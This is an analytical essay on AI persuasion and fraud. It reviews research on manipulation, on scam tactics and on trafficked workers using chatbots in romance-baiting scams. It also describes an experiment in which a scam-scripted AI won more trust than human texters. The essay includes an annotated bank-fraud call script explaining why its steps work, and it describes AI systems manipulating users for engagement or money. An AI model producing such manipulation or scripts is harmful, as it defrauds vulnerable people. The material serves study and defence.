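# Does AI persuade people in new ways, or does it scale up existing fraud and manipulation tactics?

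## What would count as a new way of persuading people?

AI persuasion is any process in which an AI system changes what people believe or do, whether or not anyone planned the change. It includes scam emails, phone calls with cloned voices, political arguments with chatbots, and apps that send affectionate messages to lonely subscribers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that hundreds of millions of people now come across AI-generated content every day. Much of its influence on them is harmless or useful, but some is harmful, and the question is whether AI does anything to people that swindlers, flatterers and salesmen were not already doing.

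Whether AI persuades people in new ways matters for defence, because old defences can fail against a new method. Someone who hangs up on a false bank official and rings the number on the back of the card is safe whether the voice belonged to a person or a program. If AI only multiplies such calls, banks and police need more of what they already have. But suppose that people tell a chatbot their secrets because they know nobody is on the other end. A warning that the caller may not be who he claims to be doesn't help them, because they already know they are talking to a program.

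### Persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides influence, the broadest term, into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion works through incentives that a person cannot resist, such as a threat of injury. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a person's beliefs or actions in a way they could, at least in theory, resist.

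Persuasion can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents the facts, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. Deception is the kind of manipulation that creates a false belief, but a manipulator can also play on guilt or longing without deceiving anyone. Rational persuasion and manipulation can be combined. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence for exercise and also shames the client's body.

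*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) uses narrower definitions. It uses "persuasion" only for offering reasons, and it defines manipulation as hidden influence, in which someone intentionally and covertly steers another person's decision by exploiting weak points in how that person decides. Persuasion and coercion both happen in the open, but a manipulated person finds out later, if at all, and then feels "played".

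This test is clear, but it excludes manipulation that is done openly. A teenager who nags for a new phone and a relative who lays on a guilt trip hide nothing, yet most people would call both manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that such people are usually trying to hide their strategy and failing, which seems implausible for the teenager. Philosophers still disagree about what manipulation is. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, groups their accounts roughly into three families: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure short of coercion. Pressure matters for chatbots because an app can openly try to make a user feel guilty for leaving. It is therefore more useful to define manipulation broadly, as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, whether or not the person notices.

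A second difficulty is whether manipulation requires intent. An algorithm that tests notifications and screen layouts and keeps whichever ones hold users longest could settle on methods that anyone would call manipulative if a human had chosen them. Some philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy deny that manipulation needs intent; others call such influence "manipulation-like" or blame a careless designer. The definition from El-Sayed and colleagues avoids the problem by describing an output's likely effect on its reader. That is enough for judging novelty, which depends on what happens in the person.

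Calling an influence manipulative also doesn't establish how much damage it did. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that manipulation can succeed against someone who remains fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy needs empirical evidence for it.

### Language models and companions

Most of the systems discussed here run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from text and use them to produce new text. During pre-training, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples. They then shape how it behaves in conversation through post-training, which may involve training it further on chosen examples, or rewarding the answers that human raters prefer and penalising the rest.

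A model can pick up persuasive habits from its training text, which contains many human attempts to persuade, or from raters, who may prefer an answer for bad reasons. A user can also ask a model to persuade someone. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) gives the example instruction "persuade X to donate money to charity", which a model can follow because it has learned what usually comes after such words.

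*Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) describes an AI companion as a chatbot marketed for friendship, emotional support or romance, often with a customisable avatar. The maker usually earns more the longer people use it, and this can directly shape the design. Burtell and Woodside (2023) note in *Artificial Influence* that the builders of Xiaoice, a companion that began at Microsoft in Asia, explicitly optimised it for the number of conversational turns per session. By the company's own figures, Xiaoice averaged 23 turns per session, against nine for text conversations between humans.

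### Tactic, lever and delivery

When people call a method of persuasion new, they can easily confuse its tactic, its lever and its delivery. A tactic is what the persuader does, such as setting a false deadline. A lever is the psychological process through which the tactic influences someone, in this case the fear of losing out. Delivery is how the tactic reaches people, including the channel, the cost, the frequency and the number of people reached at once.

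The philosopher Claudia Mills also used the image of a lever. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she wrote that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". A countdown clock on a shopping page and a market trader who shouts that only two are left use the same lever, though they differ in delivery and a little in tactic.

Lists of AI persuasion techniques often blur the difference between a technique and the psychological process it works through. El-Sayed and colleagues name flattery, mirroring, politeness and claims of shared interests as features that build trust and rapport, which fairly describes several tactics that work through one process. But their map puts personalisation at the same level as trust. Fitting a message to its reader is something a persuader does, and it has to work through some further process,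 perhaps a feeling of relevance or a fear that this particular reader has. A technique can therefore be new to such a list and still work through an old process.

Counting the tactics a model uses doesn't show whether any of them worked. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies with 10,101 participants and found that the frequency of a model's manipulative cues did not consistently predict its success in changing beliefs or behaviour. To learn what persuades people, researchers have to study the people themselves and compare how they respond under different conditions, because a transcript shows only which tactics were used.

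### Three grades of novelty

With those distinctions in place, "new" can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Grade | What changes | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| New in delivery | An old tactic becomes cheaper | Cost per target falls while success per target stays level |
| New in degree | An old tactic comes in an amount that no person could supply | Success per target is higher than for matched humans with the same script |
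| New in kind | The system pulls a lever that no human persuader could use | The effect disappears when a human does the same thing |

Suppose first that a paid worker sends a stranger warm, attentive messages every day for six weeks and then asks for money. He asks about the stranger's sick mother, remembers the job interview and says good night. He relies on people's ordinary tendency to like those who give them attention and to come to trust what is familiar. If he can keep 20 conversations going at once and one target in 100 pays (both numbers are invented), he needs an average of five rounds, or 30 weeks, to get one payment.

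If software sends the messages to 10,000 people at once, it does the work of 500 such workers. If one in 100 still pays, the six weeks bring in 100 payments, but none of those people went through anything that the worker's targets did not. The harm is far greater but the method is the same, so only the delivery is new. Bengio and colleagues cite a similar result from political propaganda, where AI-written text raised agreement by 21.2 percentage points and real covert propaganda by 23. They also caution that getting a message in front of people often costs more than producing it, so a claim that fraud has become cheaper has to count the whole operation, including the accounts, the telephone numbers and moving the money.

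The same software might also do better with each target. It answers within seconds at any hour, can keep every detail on file, and performs consistently from day to day. If three in 100 targets now pay where one did before, this extra attention may explain the increase, which would make the change one of degree. Better prose or a better list of targets could produce the same increase, so the human comparison group needs the same script and the same sort of target. In a trivia experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, people shifted their beliefs by 17 percentage points after talking to AI systems and by nine after talking to other humans. The gap is large, but on its own it doesn't show whether the AI systems' advantage came from stamina, knowledge or better arguments.

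Finally, suppose the target knows from the first day that the messages come from a machine. This is plausible, since Burtell and Woodside mention a user of the companion app Replika who called the chatbot a "wife kind of thing". If the messages still work, there are at least two possible explanations. People may respond to warmth out of habit, much as they would with a person, in which case a familiar tactic works even when a machine uses it. Or they may open up because no human is there to judge them, gossip or grow tired of them. A human persuader who is open about being human cannot offer that, so it would be a new kind of persuasion.

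To tell a new way of persuading people from a scaled-up old one, a researcher would have a human send the same messages as the AI, openly as a human, and see whether the effect disappears. The software would have to slow down to human speed, because otherwise the human would be less persuasive just from being slower, which is only a difference of degree. The researcher would also want to vary separately who writes the messages and who the target thinks is writing them, which makes four groups.

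If the effect depends on people believing that they are dealing with a machine, a human could produce it by posing as one. If it depends on who actually wrote the text, then something in the text itself is beyond human writers. Jones and Bergen take that possibility seriously. They suggest that developers who reward a model directly for persuading people might end up with arguments that work in ways the developers themselves cannot understand.

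### The disputed middle

Few people would dispute that delivering existing tactics more cheaply is new only in a weak sense, or that a means of influence with no precedent would be new in a strong sense. People disagree more about how to classify differences of degree.

El-Sayed and colleagues think that generative AI brings a "new risk profile", and they give three reasons, the first two of which concern amount. A system can adjust its approach to each reply, it can persuade someone over a long exchange in steps too small to notice, and no human reviews most of these conversations.

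Persuaders used to have to choose between reach and intimacy. Burtell and Woodside give an example from advertising. A company can pay a celebrity to endorse a restaurant to millions, but it cannot film a separate advertisement for each viewer. When a hungry user asks a virtual partner about dinner, the partner can name the restaurant that paid, in words meant for that user alone. Jones and Bergen add that a model faces none of the social and emotional consequences that make people reluctant to press a bad case. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) had already argued in *Online Manipulation* that information technology in general makes manipulation much easier and its effects potentially deeper.

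*On Artificial Intelligence and Manipulation* (2023) concludes that manipulation through AI is "not qualitatively different" from manipulation between humans, though it grants that AI may get past people's defences more often. Critics have long warned about the amount of persuasion people face, and their warnings have not held up very well. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared the target of advertising to a man assailed by demons. Four decades later, Michael Phillips gathered a large body of evidence that critics had vastly overestimated what advertising could do.

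Professionals have spent careers refining persuasion, and Jones and Bergen allow that language models may add almost nothing to the best human messages. They also allow that rival campaigns may cancel each other out. The measured gains from personalisation are modest so far. Bengio and colleagues report that some studies found effects of about three percentage points, while others found small or null effects. But they also report that people who interact with AI for longer and in more personal ways tend to find it more persuasive, which a brief experiment would mostly miss.

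The best argument for treating a difference in degree as a new way of persuading people is that some of our defences depended, without anyone noticing, on human limits. A stranger who gave someone hours of attention every week for six weeks was probably sincere, so it was reasonable to take the effort as a sign of care. Software can provide that attention with almost no human effort, so the sign loses most of its value, even though the tactic still relies on an old tendency to trust people who take trouble over us. But the paid worker with his 20 conversations had already made attention an unreliable sign of care for his own targets, so software changes only the number of people who will be misled this way.

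## Which tactics do frauds rely on, and why do they work?

Two lists are widely used to explain why long-standing fraud tactics work. The psychologist Robert Cialdini did undercover field research among salespeople and identified six principles of influence: authority, scarcity, social proof, reciprocity, liking and commitment. The second list comes from the BBC programme *The Real Hustle*. Over nine series, Paul Wilson and Alexis Conran replicated hundreds of scams on unsuspecting people, filmed them with hidden cameras and then gave the money back. In *Understanding Scam Victims*, Stajano and Wilson (2011) drew seven principles from that material.

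Neither list separates honest influence from fraud. Cialdini (2001) wrote *Harnessing the Science of Persuasion* for executives who need cooperation and can't just give orders. *Cognitive Triaging of Phishing Attacks* (van der Heijden and Allodi, 2019) points out that advertisements, company policies and phishing emails all use some variation of Cialdini's principles, so finding one of these principles in a message doesn't show that the message is false.

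### Trust, urgency, authority and social proof

Fraudsters try to win trust quickly by including details that usually appear in honest messages, such as the target's name, a bank's logo or a plausible sender's address. *PsyScam* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works using the elaboration likelihood model, a theory in which people who aren't thinking hard about a message judge it by surface cues such as familiarity and a friendly tone. In a 2017 experiment summarised in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), Moody, Galletta and Dunn sent a mock phishing email to 595 undergraduates. More of them clicked when it seemed to come from someone they knew, while their trust and distrust scores made no significant difference overall. Caller ID is a similar cue on the telephone. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019)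 ran ten mock scams on 3,000 members of a university and found that a falsified caller ID significantly affected whether people gave away their Social Security numbers.

Urgency can work in two ways. Cialdini's scarcity principle is that people value a thing more when less of it is available. Stajano and Wilson's time principle is that people in a hurry reason less and settle for a choice that seems good enough. In one of their cons, a woman rings a pub in distress about a lost diamond ring and offers $200 for its return. An accomplice posing as a customer claims to have found it and wants a reward on the spot, so the barman hands over $50 for a ring that cost $5. A 2023 study by Wright, Johnson and Kitchens provides some evidence for the effect of haste. Among 133 employees in a university's finance division, those whose workgroups were under more time pressure were more likely to fall for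 simulated phishing. The pressure came from the job rather than the email, which suggests that haste itself makes people less careful. But there were only 15 workgroups, and the busy ones may have differed in other ways.

Authority works because people learn early not to question officials. In another *Real Hustle* con, two fake policemen "arrest" a customer in a jewellery shop and take the necklace and her cash as evidence, and the jeweller is grateful to them. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) tried a mock government scam on 644 older adults. They found that 16.4% engaged without scepticism, and nearly three-quarters of that group (about one in eight of everyone tested) gave personal information. The study didn't test how many would have complied with a caller who had no official title. Knowing how an institution behaves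 offers some protection. According to ASU News' *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019), most people who received Tu and colleagues' fake tax calls and answered a survey said they already knew that the tax authority didn't make such calls.

Social proof means using other people's behaviour as a guide. In the street game called the Monte, the operator shuffles three cards and invites passers-by to bet on the winning one. The other players are all accomplices, and seeing them win reassures a target who thinks the game looks dodgy. Online, a fraudster can do the same with invented reviews or a group chat where other members post fake profits. There is weaker evidence that social proof works in email. *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy* (2024) describes an experiment in which people were best at detecting phishing that used social proof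 and worst at detecting phishing that used authority. That may be because people reading an email can't see the crowd it mentions, as they could in the Monte.

### Favours, affection, greed, fear and secrecy

Investment frauds often exploit reciprocity, the urge to repay a favour, and then commitment, the urge to act in line with earlier choices. *Forensic Schema for Psychological Manipulation in Cyber Fraud* (Wen, Ogot and colleagues, 2026) calls reciprocity "the hook" and commitment "the ratchet". A fake trading platform pays out a small profit, which makes the customer feel obliged to the "adviser" who arranged it. Once the customer has put in a larger sum, the platform demands a tax, then a fee for unfreezing the account. Refusing to pay the fee would mean admitting that the tax payment was wasted.

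Liking is our tendency to say yes to people we know and like, especially if they seem to like us back. The woman with the ring makes friends with the barman before she claims to have lost it. Romance-baiting scammers spend weeks building the same kind of rapport with their victims.

Frauds also exploit people's needs and desires. Stajano and Wilson call this "need and greed", because greed alone is often an unfair name for it. Someone who faces bankruptcy or needs major surgery may simply be hopeful, and finds it very hard to question an offer of help. Frauds also frighten people with the prospect of loss, such as arrest, a frozen account or the release of intimate photographs.

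Isolation gives a fraud's other tactics time to work by keeping away the relative or bank clerk who would have seen through the story. In one report that Ma and colleagues quote, a victim wrote that the scammers "asked us not to tell anyone about this". Some frauds get this secrecy without asking for it. In the "Nigerian" advance-fee scam, the target agrees to help move dubious money out of the country and is then afraid to call the police. Stajano and Wilson call this the dishonesty principle.

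### How the two lists compare

| Lever | Cialdini | Stajano and Wilson |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to officials | Authority | Social compliance |
| Following other people | Social proof | Herd |
| A chance about to disappear | Scarcity | Time |
| Returning favours, or simply helping | Reciprocity | Kindness |
| Keeping to earlier choices | Commitment | No direct match |
| Affection | Liking | No direct match |
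| Strong wants | No direct match | Need and greed |
| Absorbed attention | No direct match | Distraction |
| Guilt about one's own part | No direct match | Dishonesty |

Some of the matches are loose. Kindness, for instance, doesn't depend on an earlier favour. In the con that illustrates it, two strangers change a woman's tyre and lend her their car keys so she can keep warm, and she steals their car.

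The gaps in each list reflect where it came from. A salesman rarely needs the customer to feel like a criminal, so Cialdini's list has no principle of dishonesty. Most of the televised cons were over quickly, which may be why Stajano and Wilson have no separate entry for commitment or liking, the two principles that benefit most from a long acquaintance. Neither list has separate entries for fear or isolation. Stajano and Wilson say the particular principles matter less than the fact that a small set explains almost every scam they documented.

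### A call from the bank

In an invented but typical telephone fraud, the caller might say the following, with the target's replies left out.

| The caller's words | Tactic | What it works on |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm calling from your bank's fraud team." | Authority | Deference to officials |
| "Your card ends in 4471, and you bought petrol on Tuesday." | Trust, through stolen details | Familiar facts taken as proof |
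| "Someone is moving £2,900 out of your savings." | Fear | Dread of loss |
| "I've blocked the first attempt for you." | Reciprocity | The urge to repay a favour |
| "I can only hold the second for ten minutes." | Deadline | Haste |
| "Don't tell the branch. We think a member of staff is involved." | Secrecy | The absence of anyone who might object |
| "Read me the code I've just sent you." | Small request | Commitment |
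| "Now move the rest to this safe account." | Large request | All of the above |

The order matters because each line depends on the ones before it. If a stranger opened with the missing £2,900, the target would ask how he knew about it, but a fraud officer is supposed to know. The deadline only works once the target believes there is a loss to prevent. Secrecy is the most suspicious demand and would end many calls if it came first. After the fear and the deadline, it sounds like part of an investigation, and it rules out hanging up and ringing the bank, the one step that would expose the fraud.

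*The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (Ma, Yanai and colleagues, 2026) includes a similarly structured example. A customer paid $500 in gift cards to callers posing as an electricity company to stop an immediate disconnection, and later told the bank about feeling "a slight unease" at the time. The callers had "sounded so terribly official, and quite urgent". The tactics also have to suit one another. In the reports that Ma and colleagues analysed, more than 70% of scams posing as government or the law used authority, and more than 70% used fear, but they rarely used liking or social proof, which would not fit a threat of arrest.

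### What victims report

PsyScam is a benchmark that tests whether software can recognise the techniques in a scam. Ma and colleagues gathered reports from six public platforms and labelled 1,126 of them for nine techniques: Cialdini's six plus fear, promises of riches, and false familiarity. A language model proposed the labels and people checked them. In the 730 reports that quote the scammers' own messages, authority and fear were the most common techniques, with 547 cases of one and 504 of the other. The paper's text gives the higher figure to authority, but its chart gives it to fear. Urgency came next with 350 cases. Commitment had 20, social proof 19 and reciprocity 14.

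Wen and colleagues used a language model to look for 11 signs of manipulation in 10,994 victim reports from eight public sources. Two people independently labelled 228 of the reports, and the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Authority was again the most common sign, appearing in about a third of reports, but the mix of signs varied greatly by type of fraud.

| Share of reports (%) | Authority | Fear | Urgency | Commitment | Social proof | Liking |
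|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing and phishing | 73.5 | 26.4 | 20.9 | 7.1 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Sextortion | 2.6 | 81.3 | 3.3 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 7.3 |
| Cryptocurrency investment | 27.0 | 14.5 | 7.8 | 58.5 | 14.9 | 14.6 |
| Business and investment | 23.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 40.5 | 33.2 | 18.2 |
| Romance | 14.4 | 3.9 | 12.7 | 30.5 | 0.7 | 4.9 |

Commitment appears in 28% of these reports but rarely in PsyScam's quoted messages, probably because a quoted message often comes from the start of a scam, while a victim's account covers the whole scam, including later payments. Wen and colleagues also define commitment largely as demands for further fees. The two datasets overlap because Wen and colleagues included PsyScam among their sources, so their agreement on authority is weaker evidence than it would be if the datasets were independent.

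Liking appears in only 4.9% of romance scam reports, which must understate how often scammers use it, since affection defines these frauds. Wen and colleagues suggest that victims find the emotional details too personal to report, or don't describe them as something the scammer did. The model may also miss subtle cues. Reports like these are better evidence of what victims notice and are willing to write down than of everything scammers did to them.

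### Common tactics and effective ones

How often a tactic appears in fraud doesn't show how well it works, and the same was true of the chatbots that Akbulut and colleagues tested. A fraudster can claim authority in half a line, but earning someone's affection takes weeks, so authority would dominate the counts even if affection worked far better per target. Scammers also copy one another's templates. And the reports leave out most people who deleted the message, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

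The ranking also depends on which tactics the researchers look for. *Persuasion and Phishing* (2024) included distraction in its list of tactics and analysed 200 phishing emails. Distraction ranked first, with 537 coded passages, while authority appeared in 116 of the emails and social proof in seven. Distraction could not have ranked first in PsyScam, which has no category for it.

Reported losses come a little closer to measuring how well these tactics work. Ma, Yanai and colleagues collected 102,054 reports made to the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organisation, between February 2024 and October 2025. About three-quarters of the reports contained at least two techniques. Among the 6,050 reports with usable loss figures, each additional technique was associated with a 26% higher expected loss (margin of error 10% to 45%). The researchers adjusted for the type of scam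 and the length of the report, but a longer fraud leaves more time for both extra techniques and extra payments.

A better test is to send people messages that differ only in their tactics. In an experiment published in 2014 and summarised by Hydari and colleagues, Wright, Jensen and colleagues sent each of 2,624 students one of 64 versions of a phishing email that asked for a password. The versions used different combinations of Cialdini's principles of persuasion. Liking increased compliance the most, and scarcity, social proof and reciprocity also increased it. Commitment had no effect, and authority reduced compliance.

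A 2018 study by Williams, Hinds and Joinson found the opposite for authority. They analysed nine simulated phishing emails that a large British public body had sent to about 62,000 employees. Employees clicked more often on emails that used authority or urgency, and authority had the larger effect. However, the study compared tactics across only nine emails, which differed in many other ways. The 2014 experiment is more convincing about cause because it assigned its messages at random, but its result may apply mainly to students, who have less to fear from an official-sounding email than an employee does from a manager.

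Other studies are inconclusive. Van der Heijden and Allodi matched phishing emails reported by customers of a large European financial organisation to clicks on the fraudulent sites. Emails that used commitment or scarcity got more clicks, those that used reciprocity got fewer, and authority showed no clear trend, but the analysis covered only 38 emails. *SoK* (2022), a review of research on who falls for phishing, reports that people are more likely to recognise an email as phishing when it uses authority and scarcity. If so, authority and scarcity, the most common combination in bulk fraud, may also be the one people have best learned to distrust.

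How well a message fits its reader's situation may matter more than which principle it uses. In a 2017 experiment by Goel, Williams and Dincelli, also summarized by Hydari and colleagues, 7,225 undergraduates each received one of eight imitation phishing emails. On average, 13.3% clicked, compared with 37.3% of those whose email threatened their course registration. That email used fear of loss, but the loss was one that students in particular would worry about.

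Hydari and colleagues followed 19,341 university employees through 17 simulated campaigns. They estimate that clicking on one email raised the chance of clicking on the next by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, with a stronger effect when the two emails used similar cues. This fits the idea that certain people are susceptible to certain cues. But most repeat clicking reflected lasting differences between employees, and clicking on an email is a much smaller step than sending someone one's savings. None of these experiments tested the slow frauds that take the most from each victim.

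### What earlier technologies changed

Stajano and Wilson write that fraudsters used these principles for centuries before computers existed. Postal swindlers could reach people they never met. The telephone let swindlers talk to targets live, so they could hurry them and answer their objections. Email made extra copies almost free, so a scammer could send the same false warning to a whole country and profit even if very few people responded. Social media gave scammers information about each target and made it easier to fake a crowd. The Monte operator needs several accomplices in the street, but one person with a dozen accounts can now play all of those roles. Each technology changed how fraudsters reached their targets, but the targets still followed the crowd or obeyed the official for the same reasons.

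New channels changed which tactics worked best. Van der Heijden and Allodi found that liking and social proof were rare in bulk email, and they argue that tactics which depend on a person's social life and tastes don't suit a single message sent to many strangers. *SoK* cites a study which found that phishing emails came to rely more on commitment and scarcity, and less on reciprocity and social proof, between 2010 and 2015. All four tactics were old, but it is far easier to threaten a million people with account closure than to do each of them a favour.

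The cost of a long conversation fell much less. Criminal groups could share scripts and, as Wen and colleagues describe, train trafficked workers in large compounds to follow them. But someone still had to read each reply and write the next message, so tactics that need weeks of contact remained expensive.

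## What does AI change in a long romance scam?

In a romance-baiting scam, fraudsters build affection over weeks by text and then steer the victim into a fake investment. Police and journalists often call this "pig butchering", a name some researchers avoid because it dehumanises the victims. The texting takes a lot of labour, so AI should be more likely to change this kind of fraud than others.

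Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues studied AI's part in these scams in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025; published at USENIX Security 2026). They interviewed people who had worked inside the scams, ran a week-long experiment in which volunteers texted both a person and an AI, and tested whether commercial content filters could recognise the scam.

### First contact, trust-building, extraction

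Between 2022 and 2025 the researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking, and 30 had more senior or specialised roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. Charities and survivor networks helped find them, so the sample leans towards people who got out and whom a charity could reach.

Most of them had worked in Southeast Asian compounds, guarded sites with offices and dormitories that can house several scam companies. GI-TOC (2026), which researches organised crime, estimates that 300,000 people have been trafficked into the region's compounds.

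The scam has three stages, which Gressel and colleagues call the hook, the line and the sinker. In the hook, a worker makes first contact by sending a "wrong number" text to a stranger or by writing from a dating profile set up with an identity that costs $70 to $100. In the first few conversations, the worker has to find out the target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then decides whether to continue.

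The team wants people who have money and who seem lonely, responsive and trusting. It drops those who reply rarely, keep raising doubts or have little to invest. The worker moves the rest to an encrypted app, supposedly for privacy, where the dating site's safeguards don't cover the conversation. One worker described persuading targets to delete their dating apps to show that the relationship was serious. The real reason was that the scammers' own accounts on the app were about to change.

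During the line, the worker builds trust over weeks or months by writing every day, sharing the target's interests and gradually revealing an invented past. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The scammers chose that industry because most men wouldn't ask for details and it made her seem not to need their money. This stage relies mainly on liking. The character occasionally mentions investments as something she happens to be good at.

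In the sinker stage, the scammers take the victim's money. Once the target trusts the character, the worker hands the conversation to a senior colleague, who introduces a fake trading platform. The fraud then relies on commitment. The victim receives a small payout, deposits larger sums and is then charged invented fees. Some victims resist for a long time. One told the researchers that the scammer praised this caution, apologised for causing discomfort and suggested that the victim help manage the scammer's account instead. Later he talked about moving to the same city and building a life together.

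Much of this work is scripted. A Malaysian survivor said that "we just had to copy and paste", although the training also covered personality types and how to give a target "emotional value". OPB's *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people* (2026) describes a script with a life story for a character called Mila, who had lost her husband to leukaemia when their daughter was a baby. The story included childhood memories of other girls bullying her and of her parents sending her to an uncle in South Africa.

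In one division of about 300 staff in Myanmar, 87% worked on the first two stages, and the other 13% handled extraction, management, money laundering and technology. The paper's abstract applies this split to scam labour in general, but a single division is not enough evidence for that. The basic pattern does look common, since 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic handovers from one worker to another. Most of the labour goes into friendly, partly scripted text, which language models produce easily.

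### What scam workers use AI for

The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. At least three-quarters described using language tools to polish the tone of a message, to translate, and to draft a reply from the victim's pasted messages. Brief video calls with a swapped face were equally routine. Fewer than 35% described anything closer to automation, such as generating many versions of an opening text or having one worker answer several victims at once with AI-written replies.

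A survivor of KK Park, a compound in Myanmar, said in Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) that many of the forced labourers around him used the free version of ChatGPT to write their messages. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported that most of the scammers it had banned were adding AI to their existing methods. A company representative told Fox News in *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data* that the scams were "very much the same as they've always been". OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying its product adds nothing new to fraud, and it sees only the accounts it catches, but the workers' own descriptions match its account.

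The tools do change how many people one worker can reach. The Associated Press's *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. Using software built on American AI models, he played a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella and had four days to make each victim fall in love. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people while supervisors walked among the desks with electric batons. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in a single month. At 100 conversations a shift, he could not have sent most of them much more than an opening message.

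The bosses in this compound shortened the courtship from weeks to days and used the time AI saved to approach more people, rather than to give each victim more of a worker's attention. Even on a 12-hour shift, a worker handling 100 conversations has about seven minutes for each.

In *Deceptive by Design*, Di Girolamo (2026) examined two sets of software that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they had used. One translates chats into more than 100 languages and includes a role-play chatbot that can suggest what a person in a given profession would say. The other puts 15 messaging platforms on one screen, suggests or sends replies, and shows whether a colleague has already spoken to a target. Its marketing also advertises "sentiment analysis", which tracks changes in the emotional tone of a target's replies. A manager could use this to see which workers were having an effect on their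 targets. The investigation relied on the software's code and marketing, so it is better evidence of what the tools could do than of how often anyone used each feature.

### Why people still do the work

None of the insiders reported a scam that AI ran from beginning to end, or even a fully automated trust-building stage. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to the models. Text messages cost little to generate, but the compounds have also pushed down the cost of labour by brutal means, such as inflating the price of basic amenities to keep workers in debt. One insider described a bill for "breathing seaside air". A forced worker who pastes messages into a free chatbot also gives the company most of the benefit of AI without the expense of building a system.

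Extraction stayed with senior staff because it is short, it calls for improvisation when a victim resists, and a mistake can waste weeks of preparation. The bosses didn't trust most of their own workers with it either.

First contact is the most automated stage. Ling Li, one of the paper's co-authors, told Fortune (2025) that AI already wrote and sent the opening messages in some centres, and that language models might eventually take over the later steps. Gressel and colleagues call full automation inevitable, partly because they expect police raids to make large groups of forced workers harder to keep, which would push the syndicates towards software.

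Events in 2026 give that prediction a first test. Cambodia ended a year-long crackdown that summer and announced that no compounds remained. Amnesty International had counted 86 in April, up from 53 a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026). Many bosses responded to the crackdown by moving and splitting up their operations. *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) describes a group that rented a hotel in Vietnam in June and ran romance scams from it with equipment brought from Cambodia. Police charged 88 foreigners and one Vietnamese citizen, which suggests that the operation still needed many workers.

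The syndicates are also still hiring people. In late October, a recruiter on Telegram offered a model $4,000 to $5,000 a month for night shifts in Pakistan. An analyst who has read thousands of such advertisements told Le that this is typical of jobs making video calls in romance scams. OpenAI found a scam network that used AI-made images to advertise jobs in Cambodia.

The prediction could still come true. Le reports that volunteers increasingly do the jobs that trafficked people used to do, and volunteers expect wages, which weakens the argument that human labour is cheaper. The evidence is also biased towards finding human workers, because researchers learn about compounds from survivors, police raids and satellite pictures, and a fully automated scam would produce none of these. In June the Associated Press reported that security experts feared full automation would soon be common, which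 suggests it was not yet common, but nobody can rule out that some groups have already done it.

### A week of texting with a person and an AI

Gressel and colleagues ran an experiment on trust-building to test whether automation would make the scam more persuasive as well as cheaper. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer agreed to text two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI, but the volunteers thought both were people.

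The human partners worked at the lead author's university and had six hours of training. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on real scam scripts, though the researchers kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app in place of the fake trading platform.

Volunteers then rated how much they trusted each partner. The AI scored higher overall (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in the partner, and for a sense of connection. The AI's lead on reliability, such as whether the partner would keep a promise, was not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

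The AI also persuaded more of the 22 volunteers to install an app. About ten (46%) did so at the AI's request, compared with about four (18%) at the human partners' request.

### How far the result can be trusted

Every volunteer rated both partners, which strengthens the comparison. A trusting person would tend to rate both highly, so differences in people's general willingness to trust can't explain the gap. But the study was small, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, which the paper attributes to a lack of time or interest. Those who lost interest may have found one of their partners dull. If that partner was more often the AI, the ratings from the people who stayed would make the AI look better than it was.

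The result for the app is weaker than the result for trust. The paper calls the difference significant but gives no test for it, and whether it is significant depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, a standard test for paired answers gives a probability of about 3% that a gap this large would arise by chance. If none of them did, the probability is about 18%. The difference passes the usual 5% threshold only if all four installed both.

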